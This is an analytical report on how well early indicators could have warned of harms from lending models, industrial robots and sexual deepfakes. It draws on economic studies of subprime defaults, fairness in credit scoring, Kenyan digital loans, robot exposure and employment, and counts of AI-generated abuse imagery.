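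House prices strongly affect default rates because borrowers who can't keep up their payments can sell if the house is worth more than they owe. Suppose a couple owe $180,000 on a house they bought for $200,000, and one of them loses a job. If the house has gained 10 per cent in value, they can sell it for $220,000, repay the loan and keep $40,000 before costs. If it has lost 15 per cent, a sale leaves them $10,000 short, and they are much more likely to default. The loan was equally risky in both cases, but in the first the lender records it as a success.

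Demyanyk and Van Hemert then repeated the analysis using only the data available at the end of 2005 and found the same steady rise. They conclude that the deterioration should have been apparent by then. The 2006 and 2007 loans did badly whether the interest rate was fixed or variable and whether or not the borrower had fully documented their income, so watching only the most notorious kinds of loan would have missed much of the problem.

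Between 2001 and 2007, borrowers with high loan-to-value ratios paid a growing premium in their interest rates. The economists take this as evidence that the firms pooling the loans knew these borrowers were becoming riskier. The firms kept buying the loans but charged more for the risk.

### Why the models underpredicted defaults

The term v shows only that something was getting worse. Rajan, Seru and Vig (2015) offer an explanation in *The failure of models that predict failure*. Investors priced loans on the characteristics lenders reported, such as the credit score. A lender that planned to sell a loan therefore had a reason to make loans that looked good on those characteristics, even when other information it had, or could have gathered, suggested that the borrower would struggle to repay.

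In a hypothetical example, half the applicants with a credit score of 600 have a 5 per cent chance of defaulting, and the other half, whose jobs are insecure, have a 25 per cent chance. In 1998 a loan officer interviews them all and turns down the second half, so only 5 per cent of the borrowers default. By 2005 the lender sells its loans and has stopped interviewing, so it lends to everybody, and 15 per cent default. A model fitted to the 1998 loans still predicts 5 per cent. This failure illustrates the Lucas critique, the economist Robert Lucas's warning that statistical relationships can break down when people change their behaviour.

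In their 2009 working paper of the same title, Rajan, Seru and Vig measure both the change in behaviour and the size of the error. Credit scores and loan-to-value ratios accounted for 3 per cent of the variation in subprime interest rates in 1997 and almost 50 per cent by 2006, which suggests that lenders were relying much less on other information.

The economists fitted a default model to loans from 1997 to 2000, when lenders sold relatively few of them, and used it to predict which later borrowers would default within two years. Of the loans made in 2004, 13.9 per cent defaulted, and the model's prediction was too low by 7.8 percentage points, more than half the actual rate. Its predictions were too low by 14.7 points for 2005 loans and 25.5 points for 2006 loans. Updating the model every year with the latest loans reduced the 2005 and 2006 errors only to 8.3 and 15.1 points.

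Three checks support their explanation. First, the errors were larger for borrowers with low credit scores and, from 2003, for those with little documentation. These were the people about whom a conversation would have revealed most. Second, the economists fitted the model to data from the late 1990s and used it to predict defaults on poorly documented loans from 1999 and 2000, before lenders' incentives had changed much. The average error was close to zero. Third, about half of the error remained even when they gave the model the actual change in house prices over the two years after each loan, which no forecaster could have known.

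Gerardi and colleagues put more weight on house prices. They fitted a model to loans from 1999 to 2004, of which 4.60 per cent had defaulted within a year, and applied it to loans from 2005 and 2006. The later borrowers had smaller down payments and less documentation, but slightly better credit scores. The model predicted that 4.55 per cent of them would default, but 9.28 per cent did. The average loan from 2006 also did worse than the riskiest category of loan from 2004. This evidence suggests that the recorded changes in lending were far too small to explain the rise in defaults.

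They split the growth in foreclosures into two parts:

growth in foreclosures = (sensitivity of foreclosures to house prices) × (change in house prices).

Gerardi and colleagues found that analysts in 2005 could have estimated fairly well how sensitive subprime losses were to house prices, and that many had. In August 2005 a large investment bank calculated that a typical pool of subprime loans would lose 17 per cent if house prices fell by 5 per cent. By the time Gerardi and colleagues wrote, market prices implied a loss of 18.3 per cent. But the bank had called this scenario a "meltdown" and given it a probability of 5 per cent. The scenario therefore added less than one percentage point to the expected loss (0.05 × 17 = 0.85), even though a national fall in prices would hit every pool at the same time.

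The industry's data also made the sensitivity look smaller than it was, because they tracked loans rather than owners. Suppose a woman refinances her house three times to keep up with her payments and then loses it. Loan records show three repaid loans and one default, a failure rate of 25 per cent. Ownership records show one owner and one foreclosure, a rate of 100 per cent. Gerardi and colleagues found ownership records in Massachusetts that went back to a housing slump in the early 1990s, and forecasts based on these predicted more foreclosures. As far as they could tell, hardly anyone in the industry used them.

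The two accounts conflict less than they first appear to. Gerardi and colleagues show that the *recorded* changes in the loans cannot explain the defaults, whereas Rajan and colleagues mostly discuss changes that nobody recorded. Gerardi and colleagues also found an example of unrecorded risk. Borrowers whose mortgage was exactly 80 per cent of the house's value defaulted more often than those with slightly higher ratios, apparently because many had taken out a second loan that investors could not see. They acknowledge that unseen deterioration in the loans could account for part of their model's error, and that no research had yet separated this effect from errors in how the model linked house prices to foreclosures.

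Falling prices are unlikely to explain the errors on the 2004 loans, because the national house-price index did not fall below its level of two years earlier until August 2007. Lower lending standards probably made borrowers more vulnerable, and the fall in prices then led to more foreclosures than either would have caused alone.

But securitization can't be the whole reason such models fail. Kiefer and Mayock tested models that predict mortgage default on loans made between 2004 and 2016. Private securitization collapsed around 2008 and had not recovered by 2016, yet both traditional models and machine-learning methods such as random forests still quickly became inaccurate when applied to loans from other years.

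They attribute the failures to changes in the link between what a lender knows when it makes a loan and what later happens to the borrower. For example, a small down payment is a stronger sign of default when house prices are about to fall than when they are about to rise. Fitting the models to a mixture of good and bad years helped the traditional models but did little for the random forest. A lender that switches to a more sophisticated scoring model may therefore be just as unprepared for the next downturn.

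### What somebody could have read in 2005

By the end of 2005, an analyst with the commercial data and a standard method could have known that each year's subprime loans were riskier than the previous year's, and that a modest fall in house prices would cause very heavy losses. The analyst could have warned how vulnerable borrowers were but could not have forecast when they would default, because nobody could have known that prices would peak in mid-2006.

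A warning of that kind would have been useful because regulators could have insisted on larger down payments, and banks could have held more capital against the loans, without knowing when a crisis would come. Borrowers were locked in once they signed, so a warning at the end of 2005 would have come too late for the 2.27 million loans from that year in the database used by Demyanyk and Van Hemert. The database also contains 1.77 million loans from 2006 and 316,000 from 2007. All of those roughly 2.1 million borrowers took out their loans after the decline had become measurable, though many of them would never have defaulted.

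American regulators responded slowly. In December 2005 they proposed guidance on unconventional mortgages, such as those that let borrowers put off repaying the principal, and issued it in October 2006. They issued a separate statement on subprime lending in July 2007, when the market was already collapsing. The lead time for protecting the 2006 borrowers was a few months at most, and the regulators took longer than that to respond.

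On the remaining tests, the vintage measure does well on timing, since it rose for years before the wave of foreclosures. It does less well on causation because it is a residual, so it would pick up any mistake in the equation. If house prices had kept rising until 2010, a warning in 2005 would also have looked like a false alarm for five years, and investors who bet against the loans would have paid heavily while they waited. The raw delinquency rate was misleading in both directions, since it was high for the 2001 loans, which were comparatively good, and low for the 2003 and 2004 loans, even though quality was falling.

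### When a loan harms the borrower

In the crisis, lenders and borrowers mostly lost together. *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (Liu, Dean and colleagues, 2018) examines a case in which their interests differ. It analyzes whether rules that make lending fairer between groups leave the disadvantaged group better off after borrowers repay or default.

Their model has a single step. A person with credit score x applies for a loan and, if approved, repays it with probability ρ. Repaying raises the person's score and defaulting lowers it. In their simulation a repaid loan adds 75 points and a default removes 150. These are assumptions, not measurements. The expected change in the score of an approved borrower is then

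75ρ − 150(1 − ρ) = 225ρ − 150,

which is positive only if ρ is greater than 150/225, or two in three. A loan to somebody with a 60 per cent chance of repaying lowers that person's score by 15 points on average, though most such borrowers will repay. The model assumes that people whom the lender refuses keep the score they had.

The lender does a similar calculation for its own profit. If a default costs it four times what a repaid loan earns, it breaks even when ρ = 4(1 − ρ), so it lends only to people with at least an 80 per cent chance of repaying. If a default costs ten times as much, the threshold is 10/11, about 91 per cent. Both thresholds are stricter than two in three. In this model, a lender that cares only about profit therefore never lowers a group's average score, but it refuses people who would have gained from a loan.

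Approving more people helps at first but can do damage later. In a hypothetical group of 100 applicants, 20 have a 90 per cent chance of repaying, 20 have a 70 per cent chance and 60 have a 50 per cent chance. The lender approves the safest applicants first.

| Applicants approved | Average change in the group's score |
|---|---|
| 20 | +10.5 |
| 40 | +12.0 |
| 60 | +4.5 |
| 80 | −3.0 |

A lender with the 80 per cent threshold stops at 20. The group would do best at 40. At 60, its average score still rises, but by less than if the lender had pursued only profit. At 80, the score falls.

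A rule that requires equal approval rates can push a lender to approve so many loans in a disadvantaged group that the group's average credit score falls, particularly if the group is small and the lender doesn't want to turn away good customers in the larger one. Liu and colleagues tested this on 301,536 American credit scores from 2003, using the real repayment rates of Black and white borrowers. When a default cost the lender four times what it earned on a repaid loan, equal approval rates lowered the Black group's average score. When a default cost ten times what a repaid loan earned, they did not, because the lender was more cautious and approved a smaller share of both groups. Another rule, which requires the lender to approve the same share of those who would repay in each group, caused no decline in either case.

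This is a weak argument against fairness rules, though it is sometimes used as one, because the result depends on the values 75 and 150 and on the lender knowing ρ. Liu and colleagues point out that wider approval is less likely to do harm if the lender underestimates how reliably the disadvantaged group repays. A credit score is also only a proxy for how well somebody is doing. A loan that pays for van repairs, for example, may leave the borrower better off even if their score falls.

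In *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) build on the same model to study when a fairer rule would have been better for the lender too. Lenders usually compare rules on past applicants, where a fairer rule costs them money. But applicants come back with scores that earlier decisions have changed. With the figures above, a borrower at the lender's 80 per cent threshold gains 225 × 0.8 − 150 = 30 points on average. Approving this person costs the lender nothing on average now and probably gives it a better customer next time.

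Valdrighi and colleagues prove that under this kind of condition, once borrowers' scores have changed, a lender that gives fairness little or no weight does worse than one that gives it somewhat more. This holds if the rule never lowers any group's approval rate. If the rule may also reject more people from the advantaged group, the result requires the lender to gain more from one group than it loses on the other. They also found that, on real credit scores, very small weights on fairness were a poor choice for both sides when the lender counted only the loans it had made.

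They also found that a rise in a model's accuracy can be a bad sign. Lenders closely watch accuracy, the share of predictions that are right, but it can rise because borrowers' prospects have got worse, since people who will almost certainly default are easy to classify.

All of this assumes that somebody knows how loans affect borrowers. *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (2022) presents a method that doesn't need a formula for this effect if the lender collects data on what happened to earlier borrowers, such as their savings rate two years after the decision. Such data would measure the harm directly, but any new lending model would be in use for two years before the first results arrived.

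### Gaps between groups

Differences in price, approval and accuracy are easier to observe. In *Consumer-Lending Discrimination in the FinTech Era*, Bartlett, Morse and colleagues (2022) separated unequal prices from unequal risk. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac guarantee many mortgages against default and charge for this according to a grid of credit scores and loan-to-value ratios. Because of the guarantee, default risk gives lenders no reason to charge borrowers in the same cell of the grid different rates. Black and Latino borrowers still paid higher rates, which cost them more than $450 million a year in total across the loans studied. The gap on these mortgages was about the same at online lenders that relied on algorithms as at other lenders, but on mortgages insured by the Federal Housing Administration it was smaller at the online lenders.

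Better prediction may widen such gaps. *Predictably Unequal?* (Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues, 2022) compared traditional and machine-learning models for predicting default on American mortgages, and found that Black and Hispanic borrowers were less likely to gain from the switch to machine learning. The effect came mostly from the new models' greater flexibility in fitting the data, and less from any ability to infer a borrower's race.

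Blattner and Nelson (2021) found in *How Costly Is Noise?* that credit scores predict default less precisely for minority and low-income applicants, mainly because their credit files contain less information. A more sophisticated model can do little to improve predictions when a file has very few entries. They estimated that making the scores equally precise for everyone would remove about half of the difference in mortgage approvals between these groups and other applicants.

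These gaps record harm already done to people whom lenders have refused or overcharged, but they can also be an early warning of slower harms, such as when a family rents through ten years of rising house prices and can never buy at the old price. US mortgage lenders have to report applications by race, so outsiders can monitor the gaps in mortgage lending. For most other loans, American rules generally stop lenders from asking about race, which protects applicants but makes discrimination harder to measure. The most popular measure, the gap in approval rates, can mislead, since Liu and colleagues show that closing it completely may leave the disadvantaged group with lower credit scores.

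Lenders could do more of this measurement themselves. In July 2025 the student-loan company Earnest agreed to pay $2.5 million to settle allegations by the Massachusetts attorney general that it had failed to test its AI underwriting model for unfair effects. The model used the average default rate at the applicant's college, which the attorney general said disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants. A lender can check a variable like that before it makes any loans, which is earlier than most other harms from automated lending can be detected. It can run the model on past applications and compare the results for each group.

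### Mobile loans in Kenya

In Kenya, automated lending reached millions of people who had never had a credit file. In 2012 the phone company Safaricom and the Commercial Bank of Africa launched M-Shwari, which used customers' phone and mobile-money records to decide within moments whether to lend. A 30-day loan carried a fee of 7.5 per cent, or roughly 90 per cent a year before compounding. Dozens of lending apps followed, many of them unregulated.

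Warning signs appeared within a few years. CGAP, a research partnership on financial inclusion based at the World Bank, reported in 2018 that about half of Kenya's digital borrowers had repaid a loan late and 12 per cent had defaulted. MicroSave Consulting reported in 2019 that 2.2 million Kenyans had bad digital loans taken out between 2016 and 2018, and that about half of them owed less than $10. Lenders reported these debts to credit bureaus. A bad listing could keep people from getting other loans and sometimes jobs, because some employers asked for a certificate of good credit.

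The arithmetic of Liu and colleagues applies here with different numbers. If a repaid loan brings the borrower a benefit g and a default does damage d, the borrower gains on average only if the chance of repaying is greater than d/(g + d). When the loan is worth a few dollars and a default can lead to years on a blacklist, d may be ten times g, and the borrower would need a 91 per cent chance of repaying to break even. The lender risks only the few dollars, so it may be willing to lend to people who are much less likely to repay. This reverses the assumption in the American simulation that the lender is always the more cautious of the two.

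The loans also did some good. *Fintech and Household Resilience to Shocks* (Suri, Bharadwaj and Jack, 2021) compared people just above and just below M-Shwari's credit score cutoff, who were otherwise very similar. Households that qualified were 6.3 percentage points less likely to go without something they needed after a setback such as an illness. Loans can therefore benefit the average borrower even when default rates are high, and a regulator who had banned these loans in 2015 would have removed that benefit.

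Late payments were a leading indicator of blacklisting, and lenders could see them from the first month, while the public had to wait for surveys. The causal link was unusually clear because the lenders themselves had borrowers listed for missed payments. This also made the harm easy to reduce without stopping the loans. In April 2020, about two years after CGAP's survey, Kenya's central bank ended blacklisting for debts below 1,000 shillings (about $10) and barred unregulated digital lenders from reporting to the credit bureaus. A law passed in late 2021 required those lenders to get licences. Most people on the blacklist could still recover, because a listing can be removed, while a foreclosure usually can't be undone. But the central bank could have set the same minimum debt in 2012, before anyone had defaulted.

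## Industrial robots and local employment

Robots can harm people who never encounter them. If a car plant replaces its welders with robots, a hairdresser across town may lose customers. A survey of robot users would miss her, so economists have tried to work out which tasks machines can do and where the people who do those tasks live.

The International Federation of Robotics (IFR) defines an industrial robot as a machine that runs automatically and can be reprogrammed for different tasks, such as welding, painting or packaging. The number of robots in the United States and western Europe quadrupled between 1993 and 2007. The car industry used more of them than any other industry.

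### Which jobs are routine?

*The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change* (Autor, Levy and Murnane, 2003) defines a task as routine if a machine can do it by following explicit programmed rules. Moving a windscreen into place on an assembly line is routine, but persuading a customer is not, because nobody can write down all the rules for doing it.

To score jobs, they used the *Dictionary of Occupational Titles*, for which US government examiners had observed workplaces and rated more than 12,000 occupations. Two of the ratings represented routine work: how far a job involves keeping to set limits, tolerances or standards, and how much finger dexterity it requires. Three others represented non-routine work: planning and directing activities, mathematical reasoning, and coordination of eye, hand and foot. For each industry the economists calculated

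routine share = 100 × R/(R + N),

where R is the sum of the two routine scores and N is the sum of the three non-routine scores.

Industries with more routine work in 1960 later adopted more computers, as we would expect if this measure could have given a warning. An industry whose routine share was 10 points higher in 1960 ranked on average 19 percentile points higher for computer use in 1997. But the routine share accounted for only 10 per cent of the variation in computer use between industries, so it was a poor guide to any particular one. The economists also had the benefit of hindsight, because by 2003, when they were writing, it was clear what computers were good at. They do, however, trace many of their ideas to an essay that Herbert Simon published in 1960.

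An industry's share of routine tasks would have been almost useless for predicting which industries would adopt robots. *Robots and Jobs* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2020) found a correlation of −0.01 between the two. Robots did most harm to people in routine manual occupations, such as machinists, assemblers and welders. But plenty of other routine work was in offices, or in industries such as textiles that installed few robots.

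What counts as routine also changes over time. Autor and his co-authors gave driving through city traffic and reading handwriting as examples of non-routine tasks, and software can now do both.

### From industries to places

Acemoglu and Restrepo wanted to know how robots affected whole local economies, including the hairdressers. Nobody had counted the robots in each American town, so they estimated each area's exposure from its mix of industries:

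exposure of an area = the sum, over all industries, of (the industry's share of the area's jobs) × (the robots added per thousand workers in that industry).

They took the job shares from the 1970 census, long before robots could have affected them. For the second factor, they used the robots added between 1993 and 2007 in Denmark, Finland, France, Italy and Sweden. They subtracted the robots each industry would have added through growth alone, so that the measure reflects a shift from workers to robots.

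They used European figures because an American company's reasons for buying robots might also affect jobs. A car maker in Detroit might install robots because its union had won higher wages, or put off buying them because of a local recession. Neither event would explain why Swedish and Italian car makers were buying robots, so European adoption is a better guide to what robots had become able to do. The IFR also had no American figures by industry until 2004.

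Suppose two towns each have 20 per cent of their jobs in manufacturing (these numbers are invented). In the first town, 5 per cent of all jobs are in car making and 15 per cent in textiles. In the second, 1 per cent are in car making and 19 per cent in textiles. Car makers add 50 robots per thousand workers, and no other industry adds any. The first town's exposure is 0.05 × 50 = 2.5 robots per thousand workers, and the second's is 0.01 × 50 = 0.5. An analyst who looked only at the size of the manufacturing sector would expect robots to affect both towns equally.

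Acemoglu and Restrepo compared 722 local areas between 1990 and 2007. For each extra robot per thousand workers of exposure, the share of people with a private-sector job fell by 0.45 percentage points relative to other areas, and hourly wages fell by 0.88 per cent. The first town would therefore lose 0.9 points of employment and about 1.8 per cent of wages relative to the second. The effect per American robot is somewhat smaller, because American industries added about 1.15 robots for each one in the European measure:

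0.45/1.15 = 0.39 points of employment, and 0.88/1.15 = 0.77 per cent of wages.

Pittsburgh and Omaha differ by about one robot per thousand workers on the exposure measure, and Detroit and West Palm Beach by about nine.

Between 1970 and 1990, before most of the robots arrived, employment and wages in the exposed areas followed much the same path as elsewhere, which suggests that these areas were not already declining. The estimates also held up when the economists allowed for imports from China and left out the most exposed places, including Detroit. Some other shock that the economists did not allow for could still account for part of the result if it hit the same industries at the same time.

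About three-quarters of the additional people without jobs had stopped looking for work. The unemployment rate counts only people who are looking, so it would have missed most of the harm.

These comparisons between places do not directly show what happened to the country as a whole. People in Omaha can buy cheaper cars because of robots in Detroit, and may spend the savings on other things. Acemoglu and Restrepo used a model of trade between areas to account for this, and estimated that one more robot per thousand workers lowered the national employment rate by 0.2 percentage points and wages by 0.42 per cent. That is about 3.3 jobs lost per robot nationally, compared with about six locally. The national figures are less certain because they depend on the model's assumptions.

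### More robots per worker, but no fewer jobs

*The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots* (Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues, 2021) estimated that the average German area gained 4.6 robots per thousand workers between 1994 and 2014, while the United States gained about one between 1993 and 2007. If each additional robot per thousand workers reduced employment by 0.39 percentage points, as in the American local estimate, employment in the average German area would have fallen by about 1.8 percentage points (4.6 × 0.39) relative to an area with no new robots. But the paper, which used much the same method as Acemoglu and Restrepo, found no effect on total employment.

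They estimated that each robot removed 1.7 manufacturing jobs but added 2.0 jobs elsewhere, mostly in firms that provide services such as cleaning, security and IT to other businesses. When they used the most controls and the stricter of their two methods for measuring uncertainty, neither estimate was clearly different from zero.

The data came from social security records, which track individual workers from job to job and so made it possible to identify who was missing from manufacturing in 2014. The table shows the effect of one extra robot per thousand workers.

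| Group | Change in manufacturing jobs, per 10,000 local jobs in 1994 |
|---|---|
| Manufacturing workers still at the same plant | +17 |
| Manufacturing workers now at another manufacturing plant | −25 |
| People who started work after 1994 | −25 |
| People from other local sectors | −5 |
| People from other regions | 0 |
| People without a job in 1994 | −9 |
| Total | −47 |

Of the 47 jobs lost, people who already worked in manufacturing account for a net loss of only 8, while people who had not yet started work account for more than half. Robots made existing workers more likely to stay at their plants, often in a new occupation with less routine work. Those who had to leave their employer lost substantial earnings.

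Strong unions may be part of the reason Germany did so much better. The estimated loss of manufacturing jobs was about three times as large in less unionised areas as in more unionised ones, although these areas may also differ in other ways. Exports could be another reason. The new service jobs came mainly from robots in the car industry, which sells worldwide and could expand as its costs fell.

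Whether young Germans were worse off is less clear. The estimated gain in service jobs for new entrants was larger than their loss in manufacturing, and in areas exposed to robots, more young people got university degrees and fewer completed apprenticeships. A study of robot adoption by the economist Steffen Müller and his co-authors found that employment did not fall for any age group and that young people benefited most from the new work robots created.

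*Robots at Work* (Graetz and Michaels, 2015) compared 14 industries in 17 countries from 1993 to 2007. It found that robots raised productivity and had no significant effect on total hours worked, though some estimates were negative and close to significant. It also found some evidence that low-skilled workers, and to a lesser extent middle-skilled workers, lost hours. In the version published in 2018, robots again did not significantly reduce total employment, but low-skilled workers' share of it fell.

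An exposure measure can therefore show where a technology will put pressure on jobs, but not how much harm will follow. The harm also depends on how easily companies can dismiss people, whether demand for the companies' products grows, and what other work is available nearby. Current AI exposure scores have the same limitation.

The German results also suggest that hiring is worth watching more closely than layoffs. An analyst watching only for mass layoffs would have missed the robots' effect on hiring, because robots did not cause any mass layoffs in Germany. A plant that stops replacing people who retire can shrink for years without dismissing anyone. But Dauth and colleagues compared only 1994 with 2014 in this part of their analysis, so they did not show that hiring fell first.

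### The 47 per cent forecast

In *The Future of Employment*, the best-known forecast of automation, Frey and Osborne (2013) estimated that about 47 per cent of American employment was at risk from computerisation, perhaps within a decade or two. Many readers took this to mean that almost half of all jobs would disappear.

Frey and Osborne estimated that 47 per cent of American workers were in occupations with a more than 70 per cent probability of being automatable. To calculate these probabilities, they worked with a group of machine-learning researchers to label 70 occupations by hand according to whether computers could take over all of the work. They then fitted a statistical model to these labels, using descriptions of how much each occupation depends on dexterity, creativity and social skill, and applied it to 702 occupations. The estimate does not account for whether automation would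 be cheaper than paying people, whether regulators would allow it, or how many new jobs would appear.

Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn (2016), in *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries*, objected that people with the same job title do different work. They used workers' survey reports of their own tasks to estimate the risk for each person's job instead of for whole occupations. They estimated the share of jobs at high risk of automation at 9 per cent, in the United States and on average across 21 countries. The share ranged from 6 per cent in Korea to 12 per cent in Austria, according to the summary in the World Economic Forum's *A robot is coming for your job?* (2016).

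An invented example shows how the estimates can differ so much. In an office of 100 clerks, 40 mostly enter data, and their jobs score 90 per cent for automatability. The other 60 also deal with customers, and their jobs score 60 per cent. The average is 72 per cent, just above the high-risk threshold, so a method that scores the whole occupation counts all 100 jobs as high-risk, while one that scores each job separately counts 40.

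The lower figure also estimates what is technically possible, so it too needs checking against employment data. In *What happened to jobs at high risk of automation?* (2021), the OECD economists Georgieff and Milanez made this check using a later set of risk scores that built on Frey and Osborne's approach. They found that between 2012 and 2019, employment grew by about 6 per cent in high-risk occupations and 18 per cent in low-risk ones. In 2022, Michael Handel of the US Bureau of Labor Statistics examined American occupations that experts had often named as threatened and found little sign that job losses had sped up.

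The risk scores thus ranked occupations with some success, but the headline number was a very bad guide to how many jobs would be lost. The forecast runs until 2033, so it could still come true. If AI does cause heavy job losses by then, many of them may be in occupations that Frey and Osborne thought safe, because AI can now do some of the creative work that they treated as an obstacle to automation.

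### How long the damage lasts

Early warning matters much less if people who lose their jobs soon find similar ones. When Acemoglu and Restrepo extended their analysis to 2014, robots' effect on employment was about 40 per cent smaller than in the period to 2007, but their effect on wages was about 40 per cent larger. They suggest that some jobs may have come back as local wages fell.

The best evidence on whether local job losses last comes from imports from China, which rose rapidly after 1990 and, like robots, affected some places much more than others. Acemoglu and Restrepo calculate that these imports lowered local employment about 2.5 times as much as robots did. In *On the Persistence of the China Shock* (2021), Autor, Dorn and Hanson found that the most exposed areas still had lower employment rates and incomes per person in 2019, although the rise in import competition had levelled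 off around 2010. Few people had moved away, apart from immigrants and adults under 40.

*Places versus People* (2025), by the same three economists and two colleagues, followed individual workers as well as places. Employment in exposed areas had more than recovered by 2019, but mostly because young people and immigrants had taken new service jobs, many of them badly paid. Few former factory workers moved into those jobs. Someone who looked only at total employment might have concluded that a town had recovered, even though a worker who lost a factory job at 45 was still earning less at 60.

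Robots may have had a similar effect on the people they displaced, although they spread more slowly than Chinese imports and usually replaced some of a plant's workers rather than causing it to close. American workers who lost their jobs to imports could apply for retraining and income support under the federal Trade Adjustment Assistance programme, but no equivalent existed for those displaced by robots.

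*Death by Robots?* (O'Brien, Bair and Venkataramani, 2022) used American death records to estimate that each extra robot per thousand workers led to about 8 more deaths a year per 100,000 men aged 45 to 54, and nearly 4 more per 100,000 women of that age. Drug overdose deaths were among those that rose, and the increase varied with the generosity of the safety net and the local supply of prescription opioids. This variation makes it hard to say how many deaths robots alone would have caused. It also suggests that governments could have prevented some of the deaths without stopping the adoption of robots.

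### What an analyst could have known in 2000

By 2000 the IFR had seven years of European figures, and the census data dated from much earlier. The United States had about 0.4 robots per thousand workers in the early 1990s, 0.7 in 2000 and 1.4 in the late 2000s, so roughly 70 per cent of the increase came after 2000. An analyst could have mapped the exposed areas several years before many of the workers there lost their jobs, but Acemoglu and Restrepo first published their map in 2017.

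That map would have been less accurate than the one they eventually drew, which used robot adoption and job losses from the same years. A real forecast would have had to use adoption before 2000 to predict losses afterwards, and the pattern of adoption changed. For example, car makers installed robots faster in the 2000s, while shipbuilders and aircraft makers slowed down. Graetz and Michaels built an index from the occupations people held in 1980, and it strongly predicted which industries would add robots after 1993. But they classified an occupation as replaceable based on what robots could do by 2012, which nobody knew in 1980.

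The causal evidence is stronger than for most indicators, at least for differences between American areas. The lead time is harder to state because the harm became hard to reverse at a different time for each worker, perhaps when he gave up looking for a job. A worker who lost his job in 2006 would have had six years' notice from a map drawn in 2000, which is enough time to retrain, but only if he knew which new occupation was safe.

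Exposure to robots would have wrongly signalled a fall in total employment in Germany, though the warning would have been right for machine operators who had to leave their plants. In the United States, the unemployment rate understated the harm because it missed most of the people who lost work. Hiring figures would have picked up the change in German factories, but they are hard to interpret. A fall in the number of apprentices at a car plant might mean that young people had lost their best chance of a good job, or that more of them had gone to university, and researchers could not tell which from their earnings for another ten years.

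## Sexual deepfakes

Acemoglu and Restrepo published their map of exposure to robots a decade after the period it covered. Researchers were much quicker to count sexual deepfakes. A sexual deepfake is an image or video, made or altered with AI, that shows a real person naked or in a sexual situation without their consent. The word "deepfake" comes from the name of a Reddit user who opened a forum for such videos of female celebrities in November 2017. Reddit removed the forum three months later, but programmers kept sharing and improving the software for making them elsewhere.

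### The 2019 count

Deeptrace, an Amsterdam company that sold deepfake detection, searched for deepfake videos in June and July 2019. Ajder, Patrini and colleagues (2019), in *The State of Deepfakes*, put the total at 14,678, which was 84 per cent more than the company had counted the previous December. Websites devoted to deepfake pornography hosted 13,254 of the videos and mainstream pornography sites another 802, so the pornographic share was

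(13,254 + 802)/14,678 = 96 per cent.

The researchers found the dedicated sites through web searches and links on forums. They searched the ten most popular mainstream pornography sites for the word "deepfake". They looked for other kinds of deepfake mostly on YouTube channels that specialised in them, so they would have missed a comic or political deepfake on an ordinary channel. The 96 per cent is therefore probably a little too high. The total is certainly too low, because it leaves out still images and anything people sent each other privately.

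The researchers identified people in the videos by taking names from the video titles and looking them up in Wikidata, a public database. Everyone they identified in the pornographic videos was a woman, and 99 per cent worked in entertainment. The high share from entertainment is largely due to this method. A schoolgirl whose classmate makes a fake video of her has no Wikidata entry, and the video is unlikely to be on a public website under her name.

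The same report describes DeepNude, an app that produced fake nude images from photographs of women. It went on sale on 23 June 2019. Four days later, a critical article drew so many visitors that the app's servers failed, and the creators withdrew it, saying that "the world is not ready for DeepNude". But copies kept circulating, so the app had become hard to remove less than a week after its release. Other people were soon selling versions that they claimed were better.

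### From celebrities to classmates

Within about a year, Deeptrace, by then renamed Sensity, had corrected the impression that only celebrities were at risk. Its report *Automating Image Abuse* (2020) examined a bot on the messaging app Telegram and found that users had publicly shared fake nude images of about 105,000 women by the end of July 2020. Users reported that 70 per cent of the targets were private individuals.

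Surveys can reach victims whose images never appear on a public site. In *Non-Consensual Synthetic Intimate Imagery* (2024), Umbach and colleagues surveyed more than 16,000 people in ten countries, and 2.2 per cent said they had been victims. In *Deepfake Nudes & Young People* (2025), the child-protection organisation Thorn reported that about one in 17 Americans aged 13 to 20 in its survey said somebody had made a deepfake nude of them. Both figures leave out people who don't know an image of them exists.

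The Center for Democracy and Technology's *In Deep Trouble* (2024) reports a higher figure, with 15 per cent of American high-school students having heard of a sexual deepfake of somebody connected with their school in the past year. This figure counts students who had heard of a case, not victims, so 150 pupils in a school of 1,000 could all be counted because of one image of one girl.

Counts of videos differ just as much from counts of people. Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for such material, hosted 43,000 sexual deepfake videos of 3,800 people at its peak in 2023, or about 11 per person, according to academic research cited in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026). *Analyzing the AI Nudification Application Ecosystem* (Gibson and colleagues, 2025) examined 20 easily found "nudification" websites and found that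 most explicitly advertised the undressing of women.

### Images, videos and reports

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds child sexual abuse images and has them removed, has monitored AI-generated ones since early 2023. Its counts moved in different directions in 2025.

| What the IWF counted | 2024 | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic AI-generated images | about 7,000 | 4,586 | 6,310 |
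| Realistic AI-generated videos | about 13 | 3,440 | – |
| Reports containing such material | 193 | 491 | – |
| Children's reports of suspected fakes of themselves | – | 397 | 420 |

The image count for 2025 comes from the Internet Watch Foundation's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery*. The first two figures for 2024 are calculated from published growth rates. The Foundation's *AI becoming ‘child sexual abuse machine’* (2026) reports a 26,362 per cent rise in videos, which implies that analysts found about 13 in 2024. Its *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026) reports 8,029 images and videos, up 14 per cent, so the 2024 total was about 8,029/1.14 = 7,043, nearly all still images.

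Still images fell by about a third in 2025, while reports rose by 154 per cent, according to The Independent's *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%* (2026). The average report contained about 36 images or videos in 2024 and 16 in 2025. One offender can make many images of the same child, so a few large collections can greatly change the image count even if the number of victims stays the same.

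bdnews24.com's *AI-generated child sexual abuse images in first half of 2026* (2026) reports that the IWF assessed 40 per cent more AI-generated images in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025. If the second half of the year matches the first, the 2026 total will be 2.8 times the 2025 total but only 1.8 times the 2024 total, because the number of images was unusually low in 2025.

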